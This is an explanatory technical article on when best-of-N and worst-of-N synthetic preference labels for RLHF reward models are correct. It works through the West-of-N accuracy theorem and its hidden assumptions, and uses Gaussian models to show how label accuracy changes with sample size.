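# When are best-of-N and worst-of-N preference labels correct?

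## What is a synthetic preference label, and what makes one correct?

A synthetic preference label is a record that one response to a prompt is better than another, based on a comparison made by a model instead of a person. Developers use these labels in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a family of methods for adjusting a language model towards answers that people like. One common way to make them is to score several responses to the same prompt with a model, then record the highest-scored response as preferred to the lowest-scored one.

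RLHF involves two models. The policy is the language model being trained. It generates responses partly at random, so two responses to the same prompt usually differ. The reward model scores each response to a prompt with a single number, which is meant to track how good people would find the response. Developers fit the reward model first, then train the policy to produce responses that score highly, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. Mistakes in the reward model can therefore end up in the policy.

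A reward model learns from preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) point out in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that people find it much easier to say which of two answers they prefer than to give either one a calibrated score. "Chosen" means only that a response was preferred to the other one in its pair. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that both answers may be wrong and the comparison may still be a good one to learn from.

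To get from comparisons to numbers, most reward modelling relies on the Bradley-Terry model, which Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assumes that every response A has a reward r(A), and that the chance of someone preferring A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the margin, which is the difference between the two rewards. If the rewards are equal, the probability is 0.5. If A's reward is 2 higher, the probability is 1/(1 + e^(−2)) ≈ 1/1.135, or about 0.88. A margin of 4 gives about 0.98. The probability depends only on the margin, so rewards of 7 and 5 give the same result as rewards of 1 and −1.

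Fitting the reward model means adjusting it to make the recorded choices as probable as possible under this formula. Each pair adds a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the recorded choice. The procedure does not check the label against anything else. If the reward model puts the chosen response 2 above the rejected one, the penalty is −ln 0.88, or about 0.13. If the label is swapped, the penalty for the same pair rises to about 2.13, so training pushes the two rewards together and eventually past each other.

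### Building a best-and-worst pair

In *West-of-N*, Pace, Mallinson and colleagues (2024) applied the recipe to training reward models. The name combines "best-of-N" and "worst-of-N", the highest- and lowest-scored of N responses to one prompt. The procedure has five steps.

1. Train a labeller, meaning a reward or preference model that will judge responses, on preference pairs that already exist.
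2. Take a prompt without any labels and sample N responses to it from the policy.
3. Score all N responses with the labeller.
4. Keep the best-of-N response as chosen and the worst-of-N response as rejected. Discard the other N − 2.
5. Add this best-and-worst pair to the training data, repeat for the remaining prompts, and train a new reward model on the old and new pairs together.

In most of their experiments, Pace and colleagues set N to 64 and mixed original and synthetic pairs in equal parts. Their labeller compared two responses at a time, which they found more accurate than scoring each one separately. Comparing every pair among the 64 responses would have taken 2,016 comparisons per prompt, so they ran an elimination tournament that took 94. It began with 32 random pairings, after which winners met winners and losers met losers until one of each remained. They also tried an optional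 filter before the fifth step, which dropped a pair if the labeller was not confident enough about it or the policy was unlikely to produce its responses.

When N = 2, the highest- and lowest-scored responses are the only two, so the labeller has to label whatever random pair the policy produces. This is ordinary self-training, an idea that Pace and colleagues trace to a 1965 paper by Scudder. A teacher model learns from a small labelled dataset and labels a larger unlabelled one, and a student model then learns from both. The student gains if the teacher's labels are mostly right, because it trains on far more examples than people could have labelled, but it also learns the teacher's errors.

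Random pairs are often hard for a teacher to label because the two responses are close in quality. Earlier work on self-training often handled this by discarding labels on which the teacher had low confidence. Pairing the highest- and lowest-scored of N responses goes further by keeping only the pair on which the teacher is most confident. That confidence is the teacher's own estimate, and the selection rule doesn't use what people actually prefer, so the method works only to the extent that the teacher's more confident labels are more likely to be correct.

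The construction has since been used for more than training reward models, and N varies. In *BEACON* (2025), a study of when to stop sampling from a language model, one training recipe drew 16 responses per prompt from the current policy, scored them with an off-the-shelf reward model and kept the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. It skipped prompts where all 16 scores were identical, because no response was best or worst. The pairs were used to train the policy directly, without training a new reward model. *Anyprefer* (2025) uses a judge model as the labeller, and the judge can use external tools before ranking the candidates. A common variant keeps the best response but draws the rejected one at random from the rest. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) analyses both versions.

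One reason for the interest in synthetic labels is that human labels are expensive. Lambert estimates that a smaller contract for human preference data costs about $500,000 and typically takes six weeks to deliver, and he expects buyers to throw out a good part of the early batches for poor quality. With a synthetic labeller, the buyer pays for computing time and gets the scores the same day. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) describes how NVIDIA trained a reward model on 10,000 human-annotated examples and then used it to rank responses for a wider set of prompts.

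The other reason is that the reward model has to judge what the policy writes during reinforcement learning, while human preference datasets often compare text from other models. In the summarisation dataset that Pace and colleagues used, the human-labelled responses were orders of magnitude less likely under the policy than the synthetic pairs were. Sampling from the policy itself, known as on-policy sampling, closes most of this gap. Lambert reports that synthetic preference data performs comparably to human data in academic work, yet frontier laboratories still treat their human preference data as a competitive advantage.

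### Three meanings of "correct"

Pace and colleagues describe their pairs as having a high probability of "being correctly labeled". That phrase can mean at least three things, and a label can be correct in one sense but not in another.

A label is correct by true reward if the chosen response is better than the rejected one. True reward is the quality that the labeller's score is supposed to estimate, and nobody observes it directly. Pukdee and colleagues use this definition in their analysis of best-of-N data. They assume an oracle that always identifies the response with the higher true reward, so every label is correct by construction and they can study what a reward model learns from correctly labelled pairs.

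A preference label is correct by majority if most people would prefer the chosen response. This is the usual standard for human datasets, where several annotators judge each pair and the developers keep the majority vote.

In the last meaning, correctness is the probability that a single annotator, drawn at random and shown the pair, would confirm the label. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) gives each annotator a preference function that returns 1, −1 or 0 for a pair, according to whether they favour one response, favour the other or are indifferent. The probability of confirmation is the share of annotators whose function agrees with the label. A reward model also has a preference function, computed from its scores, so the labeller can be treated as one more annotator.

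Suppose 60% of annotators prefer response A and 40% prefer response B. The label "A" is correct by majority, but a random annotator will agree with it only 60% of the time. A better labeller cannot raise that figure, because the other 40% reflects disagreement among people, not labelling errors. If a researcher audits 1,000 such pairs, all labelled with the majority's choice, by asking one person about each, the audit will report an accuracy of around 60%. With a majority vote of five people per pair, the measured accuracy would be about 68%, because a panel of five favours the minority's choice nearly a third of the time.

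Splits of this kind are common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined the individual annotations behind two human-labelled datasets. Setting aside cases where annotators saw only ties or slight differences, they found that annotators disagreed about which response was better on 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. Over 75% of the disagreements involved factors such as taste or vague prompts, so the disagreements are hard to dismiss as annotator error. For example, one person wants a 350-word answer about gift necklaces and another wants 50 words.

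The same study gives a reason not to infer annotator agreement from a labeller's confidence. A strong public reward model gave the chosen response an average probability of 0.84 on pairs where annotators agreed. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, it still gave one response 0.76.

If people choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes, and the reward in the formula is the true reward, then a label is correct by true reward exactly when it is correct by majority, because the probability of preferring a response exceeds 0.5 exactly when its reward margin is positive. The 60/40 pair corresponds to a true-reward margin of about 0.41. The chance of confirmation is still a separate quantity, and it approaches 1 only when the margin is very wide.

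The first two meanings can give different labels when annotators share a bias. Lambert lists preferences for long answers and for flattery among the known biases. If most readers miss an error in a long, confident answer to a medical question, the majority may well prefer it to a short, accurate one. Anyone who counts accuracy as part of the true reward will then call the majority's label wrong. Majority preferences can also tie, which corresponds to equal rewards, or form a cycle, which no set of rewards can reproduce.

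The West-of-N paper uses two standards of correctness. It describes its starting data as pairs where the probability of preferring the chosen response exceeds 0.5, which is the majority standard. Its accuracy theorem gives a lower bound on that probability, which is the chance that a random annotator agrees with the label. On the 60/40 pair, a label that favors the majority's choice scores 1 by the first standard and 0.6 by the second.

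### What decides whether the label is right

In an invented example, the policy produces four responses to each of two prompts. The labeller's error (its score minus the true reward) is the same for both prompts, but the responses to the first vary widely in quality and those to the second hardly vary at all.

| Response | Labeller's error | True reward, varied responses | Score | True reward, similar responses | Score |
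|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.3 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.15 | −0.15 |
| B | +0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| C | +0.2 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| D | +0.3 | −1.4 | −1.1 | 0.00 | 0.30 |

For the first prompt, the labeller picks B over D. It misses the best response because it underrates A and overrates B, but the label is still correct by true reward because it only has to put two responses in the right order. B's true reward is 1.6 higher than D's, so under the Bradley-Terry model 83% of annotators would confirm the label. For the second prompt, the same errors lead the labeller to pick B over A, although A is the best of the four responses. The labeller scores B 0.95 higher than A, but B's true reward is 0.05 lower. An annotator would still confirm this wrong label 49% of the time, so a small audit could easily miss the mistake.

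Correctness thus depends on the true reward, the labeller's errors, and the spread of the policy's responses. The errors can be systematic as well as random. Chapter summaries of Lambert's textbook from its publisher, Manning, give the rule of thumb that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while synthetic preference data has low noise and high bias. Noise tends to cancel over many pairs, but a labeller that overrates long answers will do so on every prompt. The choice of N affects both the spread and the errors, because a larger sample is more likely to contain responses of extreme quality and responses that the labeller badly misjudges.

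## What does the West-of-N accuracy theorem prove?

The West-of-N paper contains one formal guarantee, Theorem 4.1, which puts a floor under the share of annotators who would agree with a best-and-worst label. It involves two preference functions. For a prompt and two responses A and B, let T(A, B) be the true preference probability, meaning the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers A to B. Let L(A, B) be the labeller's estimate of that chance. Pace and colleagues assume that the estimate is never off by more than some number ε:

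|L(A, B) − T(A, B)| ≤ ε, for every prompt and every pair of responses.

This is a uniform error bound, so a single badly misjudged pair is enough to break it. The conclusion is about the pair (best, worst) that the labeller picks from N responses to any prompt:

As N grows without limit, T(best, worst) ≥ 1 − 2ε.

If the labeller is always within 0.05 of the truth, at least 90% of annotators would confirm the label. If it is always within 0.1, at least 80% would. If it is only within 0.25, the guarantee falls to 50%, which is no better than a coin toss, because a random annotator agrees with a coin toss half the time on any pair. The theorem is therefore informative only for labellers that are less than 25 percentage points from the truth on every pair.

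### The proof, line by line

For the proof, let (best, worst) be the pair in the sample with the highest value of L, and let (A, B) be any pair of responses.

1. In the limit, L(best, worst) ≥ L(A, B). The labeller picks the pair it is most confident about, and with enough samples every pair that the policy can produce becomes a candidate.
2. T(best, worst) ≥ L(best, worst) − ε. The labeller may have overrated the pair it picked, by ε at most.
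3. L(A, B) ≥ T(A, B) − ε. The labeller may have underrated the pair it passed over, again by ε at most.
4. Together these give T(best, worst) ≥ T(A, B) − 2ε. Since (A, B) can be any pair, it can be the one on which annotators agree most. Pace and colleagues set agreement on that pair to 1, which gives 1 − 2ε.

The factor of 2 is there because the labeller can make both mistakes at once. Suppose the policy produces responses A, B and C with true rewards of 2, 1.2 and 0, annotators choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, and ε is 0.1.

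| Label | True preference probability | Labeller's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.69 | 0.79 |
| A over C | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| B over C | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The labeller overrates "A over B" by 0.1 and underrates "A over C" by 0.1, so it picks A over B. The label is correct by true reward, but only 69% of annotators would confirm it, whereas 88% would have confirmed "A over C". That 69% is close to the lowest agreement the proof allows, which is 0.88 − 2ε = 0.68.

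In the same example, a larger sample makes the label worse. If the sample contains only A and C, the labeller has to pair them, and 88% of annotators agree with the label. If B is added, the labeller picks a different pair, and agreement falls to 69%. Adding responses never lowers the labeller's highest estimate, but it can raise or lower the true probability for the selected pair. The theorem gives a lower bound in the limit and doesn't imply that labels improve steadily as N increases.

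Step 2 is useful by itself because it holds for any N and any policy, and the developer can observe L(best, worst). If the labeller gives the selected pair a confidence of 0.95 and ε is 0.1, at least 85% of annotators would confirm the label. The optional confidence filter in the West-of-N recipe raises this lower bound. The later steps replace the observed confidence with a general figure that needs no scores, but they require further assumptions.

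### The 1 in the last step

The criticisms from here on are analysis of the published proof. Pace and colleagues do not make them.

Setting the highest true preference probability to 1 is an assumption, although neither the theorem nor the proof lists it as one. It means that for every prompt there are two responses on which annotators agree unanimously, or as close to unanimously as one likes. Without it, the argument only shows that

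T(best, worst) ≥ T_max − 2ε,

where T_max is the highest true preference probability for any pair of responses that the policy can produce.

A counterexample shows that the difference matters. Suppose the policy only produces two responses to some prompt, 60% of annotators prefer the first, and the labeller knows this exactly, so ε = 0. The published bound is then 1 − 0 = 1, which would mean that every annotator confirms the label. But the label is always "first over second", however many responses the developer samples, and 40% of annotators reject it.

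Under the Bradley-Terry model, T_max depends on the largest true reward gap among the responses that the policy can produce. If that gap is G, the bound becomes

T(best, worst) ≥ 1 / (1 + e^(−G)) − 2ε.

With G = 2 and ε = 0.1, the floor is 0.88 − 0.20 = 0.68, compared with the published 0.80. The table gives the floor for other values.

| Largest true reward gap G | T_max | Floor at ε = 0.05 | Floor at ε = 0.1 | Floor at ε = 0.2 |
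|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| As published | 1 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The logistic function never reaches 1 for a finite gap. In the summarisation and dialogue experiments, Pace and colleagues capped responses at 128 tokens (words or fragments of words), so there were a finite number of possible responses and therefore a largest reward gap. The published figure is therefore always too high under Bradley-Terry. The excess is only about 0.002 when G is 6, but it is 0.27 when G is 1. Pace and colleagues don't require true preferences to follow the Bradley-Terry model, so unanimity is possible in their setting, but it has to be assumed.

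The gap G also varies from prompt to prompt, but the theorem is stated for any prompt. If a competent policy is asked for the capital of France, nearly all its answers will be correct and similar, so G may be small. At ε = 0.1, the corrected floor drops below 50% once G is under about 0.85. The theorem then gives no useful guarantee for such prompts, even if the labeller is within 10 points of the truth everywhere. A developer who applies the published bound to a whole set of prompts will overstate the guaranteed accuracy most on the prompts whose responses are hardest to tell apart.

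The best defence of the last step is probably that language models can write very bad responses. Ordinary sampling can produce any string of tokens, including gibberish, and almost everyone would prefer a decent summary to gibberish. If G covers everything the policy could write, T_max may well be close to 1. But this defence requires N to be large enough for the gibberish to appear.

### Which responses turn up, and how soon

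Step 1 of the proof compares the selected pair with every pair in the space of possible responses, but the selected pair can only come from responses the policy has generated. The comparison is therefore valid only for responses with positive probability under the policy. Some sampling methods discard unlikely tokens, so a response that needs one of those tokens will never appear, whatever N is. T_max must then be taken over the remaining responses.

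Pace and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones rarer. A token that was 1,000 times less likely than the top choice becomes about 19,000 times less likely. It can still appear, so the limit is unaffected, but it typically takes many more samples to appear.

The theorem doesn't establish how large N must be before the floor takes effect. It would hold whether that happened at N = 50 or at N = 50 billion. Suppose one in a million of the policy's responses is bad enough for near-unanimous rejection. A sample of 64 then has about a 0.006% chance of including one. At N = 64, accuracy therefore depends on the gap among fairly ordinary responses, which may be far smaller than the gap across everything the policy could write. The possibility of gibberish doesn't justify using T_max ≈ 1 in a bound for 64 samples that almost never contain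 any. A guarantee for a particular N requires an assumption about how rewards are distributed among the policy's responses.

The first version of the paper, from January 2024, did not include the limit. It stated the 1 − 2ε bound without restricting N, and its proof took (best, worst) to be the top pair among all possible responses, whether or not they were sampled. Read literally, the theorem would have covered N = 2, although the same version reports that self-training with N = 2 harmed the reward model because the labels were noisy. The October 2024 revision takes the top pair from the N sampled responses and adds the limit, but leaves the last step, with its unstated 1, unchanged. Pace and colleagues presented the work as a poster at a 2024 ICLR workshop, and there appear to be no public reviews of the proof.

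The theorem also covers only the pair with the highest value of L among all pairs in the sample, while the experiments used the winner and loser of the elimination tournament. If the labeller scores each response and bases L on the difference, the two rules select the same pair. A labeller that judges pairs directly can give some other pair a higher L than the tournament's pair, and then step 1 doesn't apply to the tournament's choice. That choice can still be the better one. In the three-response example, A beats both of the others and C loses to both, so a tournament would pick A over C. More annotators would agree with that label than with the one on the pair the theorem's rule selects.

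### Why a test set cannot measure ε

Pace and colleagues used labellers with accuracies of 72.5%, 66.9% and 71.4% on held-out human comparisons from three datasets. Accuracy and ε measure different things, and neither can be calculated from the other, so an accuracy of 72.5% does not imply that ε is 27.5%.

Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the labeller favours the response that the annotators chose. It doesn't measure how far the labeller's probabilities are from the true ones. If annotators split 60/40 on every pair and one person judges each pair, even a labeller whose probabilities are exactly right (ε = 0) will score only about 60%. Conversely, suppose 95% of annotators prefer the same response in every pair, and the labeller always favours that response but gives it a probability of only 0.51. Its accuracy will be about 95%, but its ε is at least 0.44, so the theorem's floor is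 no higher than 12%.

Accuracy is also an average, while ε is the largest error on any pair. A labeller could be off by 0.02 on average over 10,000 test pairs and by 0.4 on one of them, and that one pair would lower the floor to 20%. A test set can only give a lower bound on ε, because the worst pair may not be in it. Measuring the error on even one pair takes many annotators. With 100 annotators on a 60/40 pair, the estimate of the true probability has a standard error of about 5 percentage points.

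Zhang and colleagues tested a public reward model that averaged 0.76 on tied pairs, which suggests that ε can be too large for the theorem to be useful. If a tie corresponds to a true preference probability of about 0.5, the model's average error on those pairs was about 0.26. The largest error, ε, is at least as big as the average, so the published floor for that model is no higher than 48%. A low floor isn't evidence that the labels are bad. The model's best-and-worst labels could still be very accurate, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

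Pace and colleagues saw smaller gains with less accurate labellers, which they describe as consistent with the theorem. The direction fits, because the floor falls as ε rises. But the agreement is loose, because held-out accuracy isn't ε and the floor doesn't determine how good the labels actually are. They also warn that with a very large N, the selected responses could be unlike anything the labeller was trained on, and label quality might then fall. They saw no such fall up to N = 64. The theorem assumes the same ε for strange responses as for ordinary ones, so if quality fell below the floor at a very large N, the most likely explanation would be that the labeller was never within ε on those responses.

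### Errors in scores

Many labellers score each response instead of estimating a preference probability directly. An appendix to *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) relates errors in the scores to errors in the preference probability. If each score is within δ of the true reward, on the same scale, the difference between two scores is off by at most 2δ. The logistic function's slope is at most 1/4, so the preference probability is off by at most 2δ × 1/4 = δ/2. This bound guarantees that ε is no more than 0.1 only if every score is within 0.2 of the true reward. If scores can be off by 0.5, ε may be as high as 0.25, and the theorem's floor is then no better than chance.

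A more direct argument gives a much better result from the same assumption. If every score is within δ, the highest-scored response has a true reward no more than 2δ below the best available. For it to win, its score must be at least as high as that of the truly best response, and each of the two scores can be wrong by δ. In the same way, the lowest-scored response is no more than 2δ above the worst available. The true reward margin of the selected pair is therefore at least G − 4δ, and the share of annotators who would confirm the label is at least

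1 / (1 + e^(−(G − 4δ))).

With G = 6 and δ = 0.5, the true margin is at least 4 and at least 98% of annotators would agree. Converting δ to ε first and then applying the corrected theorem gives a floor of just under 50%. (Like the theorem, this applies in the limit, once the best and worst available responses have appeared.)

The difference comes from the shape of the logistic curve. A score error changes the preference probability most when the two responses have nearly equal scores, where the curve is steep, and hardly changes it when the scores are far apart, where the curve is almost flat. The theorem uses one ε for all pairs, so the error it allows for pairs far apart in score is as large as the largest error that could occur on the closest pairs. Best-and-worst pairs tend to be far apart in score, so a single ε is a poor measure of their error.

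Both arguments still require the error limit to hold for every response. A small average error isn't enough, because picking the highest- and lowest-scoring responses may favour the ones the labeller misjudges most.

### Which sense of "correct" gives the theorem its force

The theorem adds nothing if we read "correctly labelled with probability at least 1 − 2ε" in the natural way, as the chance that the label matches a fixed right answer.

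Suppose everyone agrees on which of any two responses is better, so T is always 1 or 0. If A is the better response, T(A, B) = 1, and a labeller with an error of at most ε must give A a probability of at least 1 − ε. This is above 0.5 whenever ε is below 0.5, so the labeller gets every pair right. Labels are therefore already perfect for two responses picked at random (N = 2), and sampling 64 responses and keeping the extremes can't improve them. At ε = 0.3, the theorem guarantees only 40% accuracy, although the labeller's actual accuracy is 100%.

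This is close to the setting of Pukdee and colleagues, whose oracle is perfect, so they don't need an accuracy guarantee. They cite the West-of-N paper for the experimental finding that best-and-worst pairs can improve reward models.

Much the same happens under the majority standard if no pair divides annotators too evenly. *LLaMA-Berry* (2024), a paper on choosing between solutions to olympiad-level mathematics problems, allows true preference probabilities between 0 and 1 but requires every one to be at least some distance m from 0.5. If ε is smaller than m, the labeller will side with the majority on every pair. For example, if every pair splits annotators at least 60/40, a labeller that is always within 0.08 of the true probability will already give the majority's choice at N = 2, so selecting extremes can't make the labels more correct by that standard.

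Selection starts to matter when some pairs are closer than ε. Suppose ε = 0.1 and G = 4. If annotators split 55/45 on a pair, the labeller may give the more popular response only 0.45 and label the pair the wrong way round, so only 45% of annotators would agree with the label. For the best-and-worst pair in the limit, the corrected floor on agreement is 78%. Because this floor is above 50%, the theorem also guarantees that the label matches the majority's choice. Even a correct label on the 55/45 pair would have only 55% agreement, and the only way to raise agreement further is to choose a pair with a wider gap.

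The published figure of 1 − 2ε is both valid and useful in a narrower range of cases. For every prompt, the policy must be able to produce some pair on which annotators are practically unanimous, or the 1 in the last step is wrong and the figure isn't valid. For the figure to be useful, other pairs must be close enough for the labeller to get them wrong, because otherwise N = 2 would already give the majority's choice every time. A policy that usually writes acceptable answers of similar quality, and very occasionally a terrible one, meets both conditions, but only when N is large enough for the terrible answer to appear.

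## How likely is a correct label at a given N?

The West-of-N theorem covers only the limit of large N, but a developer has to pick a specific N, such as 4 or 64. Two simpler rules apply to any pair, regardless of the sample it came from. Predicting how accuracy changes with N requires a further assumption about how scores and true rewards are distributed, usually that they follow a normal distribution.

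### Two rules for a single pair

The confidence rule is the step of the theorem's proof that holds for any N. If the labeller's preference probabilities are always within ε of the true ones, a label with confidence c has a true preference probability of at least c − ε. If c − ε is above 0.5, the label matches the majority's choice.

The score-gap rule applies to labellers that score each response separately. If every score is within δ of the true reward, the gap between two scores is off by at most 2δ, so any pair with a score gap above 2δ is in the right order.

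In the earlier example with four responses to each of two prompts, the labeller's largest error was 0.7, so the threshold is 1.4. The pair from the varied responses had a score gap of 2.0, which guarantees a correct label. The pair from the similar responses had a gap of 0.95, so the rule doesn't guarantee its label, which was wrong.

An error that applies equally to every response to a prompt cancels out of the gap, so a labeller that scores every answer on some topic too high can still order them correctly. The errors in the example ran from −0.3 to +0.7. Subtracting 0.2 from all four leaves every gap unchanged and cuts the largest error to 0.5, which lowers the threshold to 1.0.

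Extra samples can only help a pair pass this test, because adding responses never narrows the gap between the highest and lowest scores. Once the gap exceeds 2δ, further sampling can't make the label wrong, provided the labeller is also within δ on the new responses.

### Filtering by confidence

Both rules suggest discarding pairs with low confidence or a small score gap. For the confidence filter in the West-of-N recipe, Pace and colleagues kept the pairs above a chosen quantile of confidence and used performance on validation data to decide where to put the cut. If the least confident pair that survives has c = 0.9 and ε is 0.1, every remaining label has at least 80% agreement. (How much filtering helped in practice is a matter for the experiments.)

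A quantile cutoff keeps the same share of pairs, however poor they are. If the labeller is unsure about nearly everything, the top half may still include pairs with a confidence of 0.6. A fixed confidence cutoff avoids this but could leave very little data.

The recipe's likelihood filter adds the log-probabilities of the two responses under the policy and drops the pairs with the lowest totals. This does not raise c, but it may help if the labeller makes its largest errors on responses the policy rarely writes, because dropping those pairs would lower the ε that applies to the rest.

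Nobody knows ε or δ, so a calibration check is a practical substitute for either rule. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) describes one that groups test pairs by score gap and compares each group's accuracy with the accuracy the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from the gap. If the formula predicts 95% for a group and the labeller gets 85% of it right, 85% is the better estimate for new pairs with similar gaps. This estimate is an average, and it applies only if the new pairs resemble the test pairs.

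### A Gaussian model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton proposed a simple model of labeller error in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). A response's score is its true reward plus independent noise, and in the simplest version both are normally distributed. Rescale the scores and the true rewards for a prompt so that each has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let ρ be the correlation between them. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* gives the labeller's accuracy on random pairs under this model as an integral, which simplifies to

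accuracy on random pairs = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π.

A labeller with ρ = 0 is right half the time, and one with ρ = 1 is always right.

Now take two responses whose standardised scores differ by d. A response with score s has an expected true reward of ρs, with a variance of 1 − ρ² around it. The true reward gap between the two therefore has a mean of ρd and a variance of 2(1 − ρ²), and the label is correct if this gap is positive:

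P(correct) = Φ( ρd / √(2(1 − ρ²)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

The formula works for best-and-worst pairs as well as random ones. The labeller selects on scores alone, so once we know the two scores, learning that they were the highest and lowest of 64 gives no further information about the true rewards. This depends on the responses being independent samples with independent errors.

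The labeller that Pace and colleagues used on the summarisation data was 72.5% accurate. If we treat that as its accuracy on random pairs, ρ = sin(0.225π) ≈ 0.65, and the formula becomes Φ(0.604d). The table applies this to several values of N, and its last column repeats the calculation for their weakest labeller, which was 66.9% accurate. The table's figures are illustrative calculations from the model, not measurements.

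| N | Mean gap between best and worst score, in standard deviations | P(correct) at the mean gap | P(correct), averaged over gaps | Same average, 66.9% labeller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.75 | 0.725 | 0.669 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 8 | 2.85 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 16 | 3.53 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| 64 | 4.69 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.97 |

The averages are lower than the figures at the mean gap because the gap varies from sample to sample, and an unusually narrow gap lowers accuracy more than an unusually wide one raises it.

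In this model, a labeller that gets more than a quarter of random pairs wrong mislabels only about one best-and-worst pair in 250 at N = 64, because these pairs are much easier to label. The same labeller is still poor at finding the best response. On average, the best-of-64 response has a score 2.34 standard deviations above the mean, but its true reward is only 1.52 standard deviations above the mean, which is about as good as the truly best of nine or ten responses.

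Gao and colleagues describe selection on a noisy score as acting on reward and noise in proportion to their variances. For the 72.5% labeller, the reward's share is ρ², so on average about 42% of a score gap reflects a real difference in quality and the rest is error. The label can still be right almost every time, because 42% of a very wide gap is usually enough to put the two responses in the right order.

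### How far to trust the starting figure

The illustration relies heavily on the 72.5% figure, which measures agreement with human choices. Some of those choices will have gone against the true reward, so the labeller may be right more than 72.5% of the time. If a fifth of the human choices were wrong at random, a labeller that agreed with 72.5% of them would be right on 87.5% of pairs, and ρ would be about 0.92.

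The labeller's accuracy on random pairs from the policy could also be below 72.5%. The human-labelled pairs often contained text from other models, and those responses may have varied more in quality than 64 samples from one policy, which would have made them easier to order.

P(correct) here is the probability that a label is correct by true reward, which differs from the probability that an annotator would agree with it. An experiment in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) gives some idea of the difference. It simulated human choices by applying the Bradley-Terry formula to a large reward model's scores. In 33.6% of 300,000 pairs of responses from a single policy, the simulated choice was the response with the lower reward.

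If rewards are normally distributed with the same spread on every prompt, that share corresponds to a standard deviation of about two-thirds of a reward point. A single annotator would then agree with roughly 68% of the 72.5% labeller's best-and-worst labels at N = 4 and 86% at N = 64. Even a perfect labeller would get only about 95% agreement at N = 64. An audit with one annotator per pair could therefore find 86% agreement on a dataset whose labels are 99.6% correct by true reward.

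### Why extra samples help less and less

For large N, the expected maximum of N draws from a standard normal distribution grows roughly as √(2 ln N). The mean gap between best and worst is about twice that, so the gap also grows very slowly. Going from 4 samples to 16 widens it by 1.47 standard deviations. Going from 16 to 64 adds four times as many responses but widens it by only 1.16. Doubling the mean gap from its value at N = 8 would take about 270 samples.

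The accuracy curve also flattens as it approaches 1. For the 72.5% labeller, going from 2 samples to 4 prevents about 14 wrong labels in every 100, while going from 16 to 64 prevents about 2. A developer who can generate 64 responses could use them all on one prompt to make one pair that is 99.6% likely to be correct, or spread them over four prompts to make four pairs that are each about 97% likely to be correct.

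The square-root formula gives the right rate of growth but overestimates the gap itself, especially at small N. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to choose preference pairs, approximates the gap as 2√(2 ln N) standard deviations. This gives 3.33 at N = 4, where the true mean is 2.06, and 5.77 at N = 64, where the true mean is 4.69. Using the approximation would raise the predicted accuracy at N = 4 from 89% to 98%.

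*Sample, Don't Search* (2025), a paper on choosing among sampled responses, uses a finite-sample correction that subtracts (ln ln N + ln 4π) / (2√(2 ln N)) from the expected maximum. Doubling the corrected maximum gives a gap of 4.40 at N = 64. This is a little low because the corrected formula gives the most likely value of the maximum, which is below its mean.

### Diversity among the responses

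The Gaussian formula is easier to interpret in terms of spread. Let t be the standard deviation of true reward among the policy's responses to a prompt, and let e be the standard deviation of the labeller's error. Then

P(correct) = Φ( d × (t/e) / √2 ).

For the 72.5% labeller, t/e is about 0.85. The sampling distribution determines t and may affect e. *Discretizing Reward Models* (2026) uses a similar ratio in a simpler model, where each response is either good or bad and the scores have normal noise. That ratio can differ from prompt to prompt and determines the reward model's accuracy on each one.

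Suppose the labeller's error has the same spread on every prompt, but the responses to some prompts are closer in quality. The table shows the model's predictions for this labeller at N = 64.

| Spread of true reward, compared with an ordinary prompt | Mean score gap, compared with an ordinary prompt | Accuracy on random pairs | Accuracy on best-and-worst pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 100% | 72.5% | 99.6% |
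| Half | 83% | 63% | 92% |
| One tenth | 76% | 53% | 61% |

In the last row, the label is only slightly more accurate than a coin toss, yet the score gap is still three-quarters of its usual size. Almost all of that gap is scoring error, which is large because the highest and lowest of 64 scores tend to be the ones with large errors. If one prompt in five is like this, accuracy over the whole dataset falls to about 92%, and nearly all the wrong labels come from that fifth. These mistakes are often less harmful, because the two responses are almost equally good.

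Dropping pairs with a small score gap can remove many of these pairs, and it works better when N is large. At N = 64, a minimum gap of 4.1 standard deviations (measured on ordinary prompts) would keep about 82% of the ordinary pairs and 14% of those from the prompts in the last row. At N = 4, the gaps of the two groups overlap more, and a minimum of 1.8 would keep 59% of the ordinary pairs and 34% of the others.

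Temperature is the most direct control over diversity. A higher temperature probably makes the policy's responses vary more in quality, which raises t. It may also produce odd text that the labeller misjudges more often, which would raise e. Accuracy improves only if t rises proportionally more than e. Pace and colleagues sampled at 0.7 throughout, Xiao and colleagues at 0.8, and Aouad and colleagues at 1, but comparing their results can't isolate the effect of temperature.

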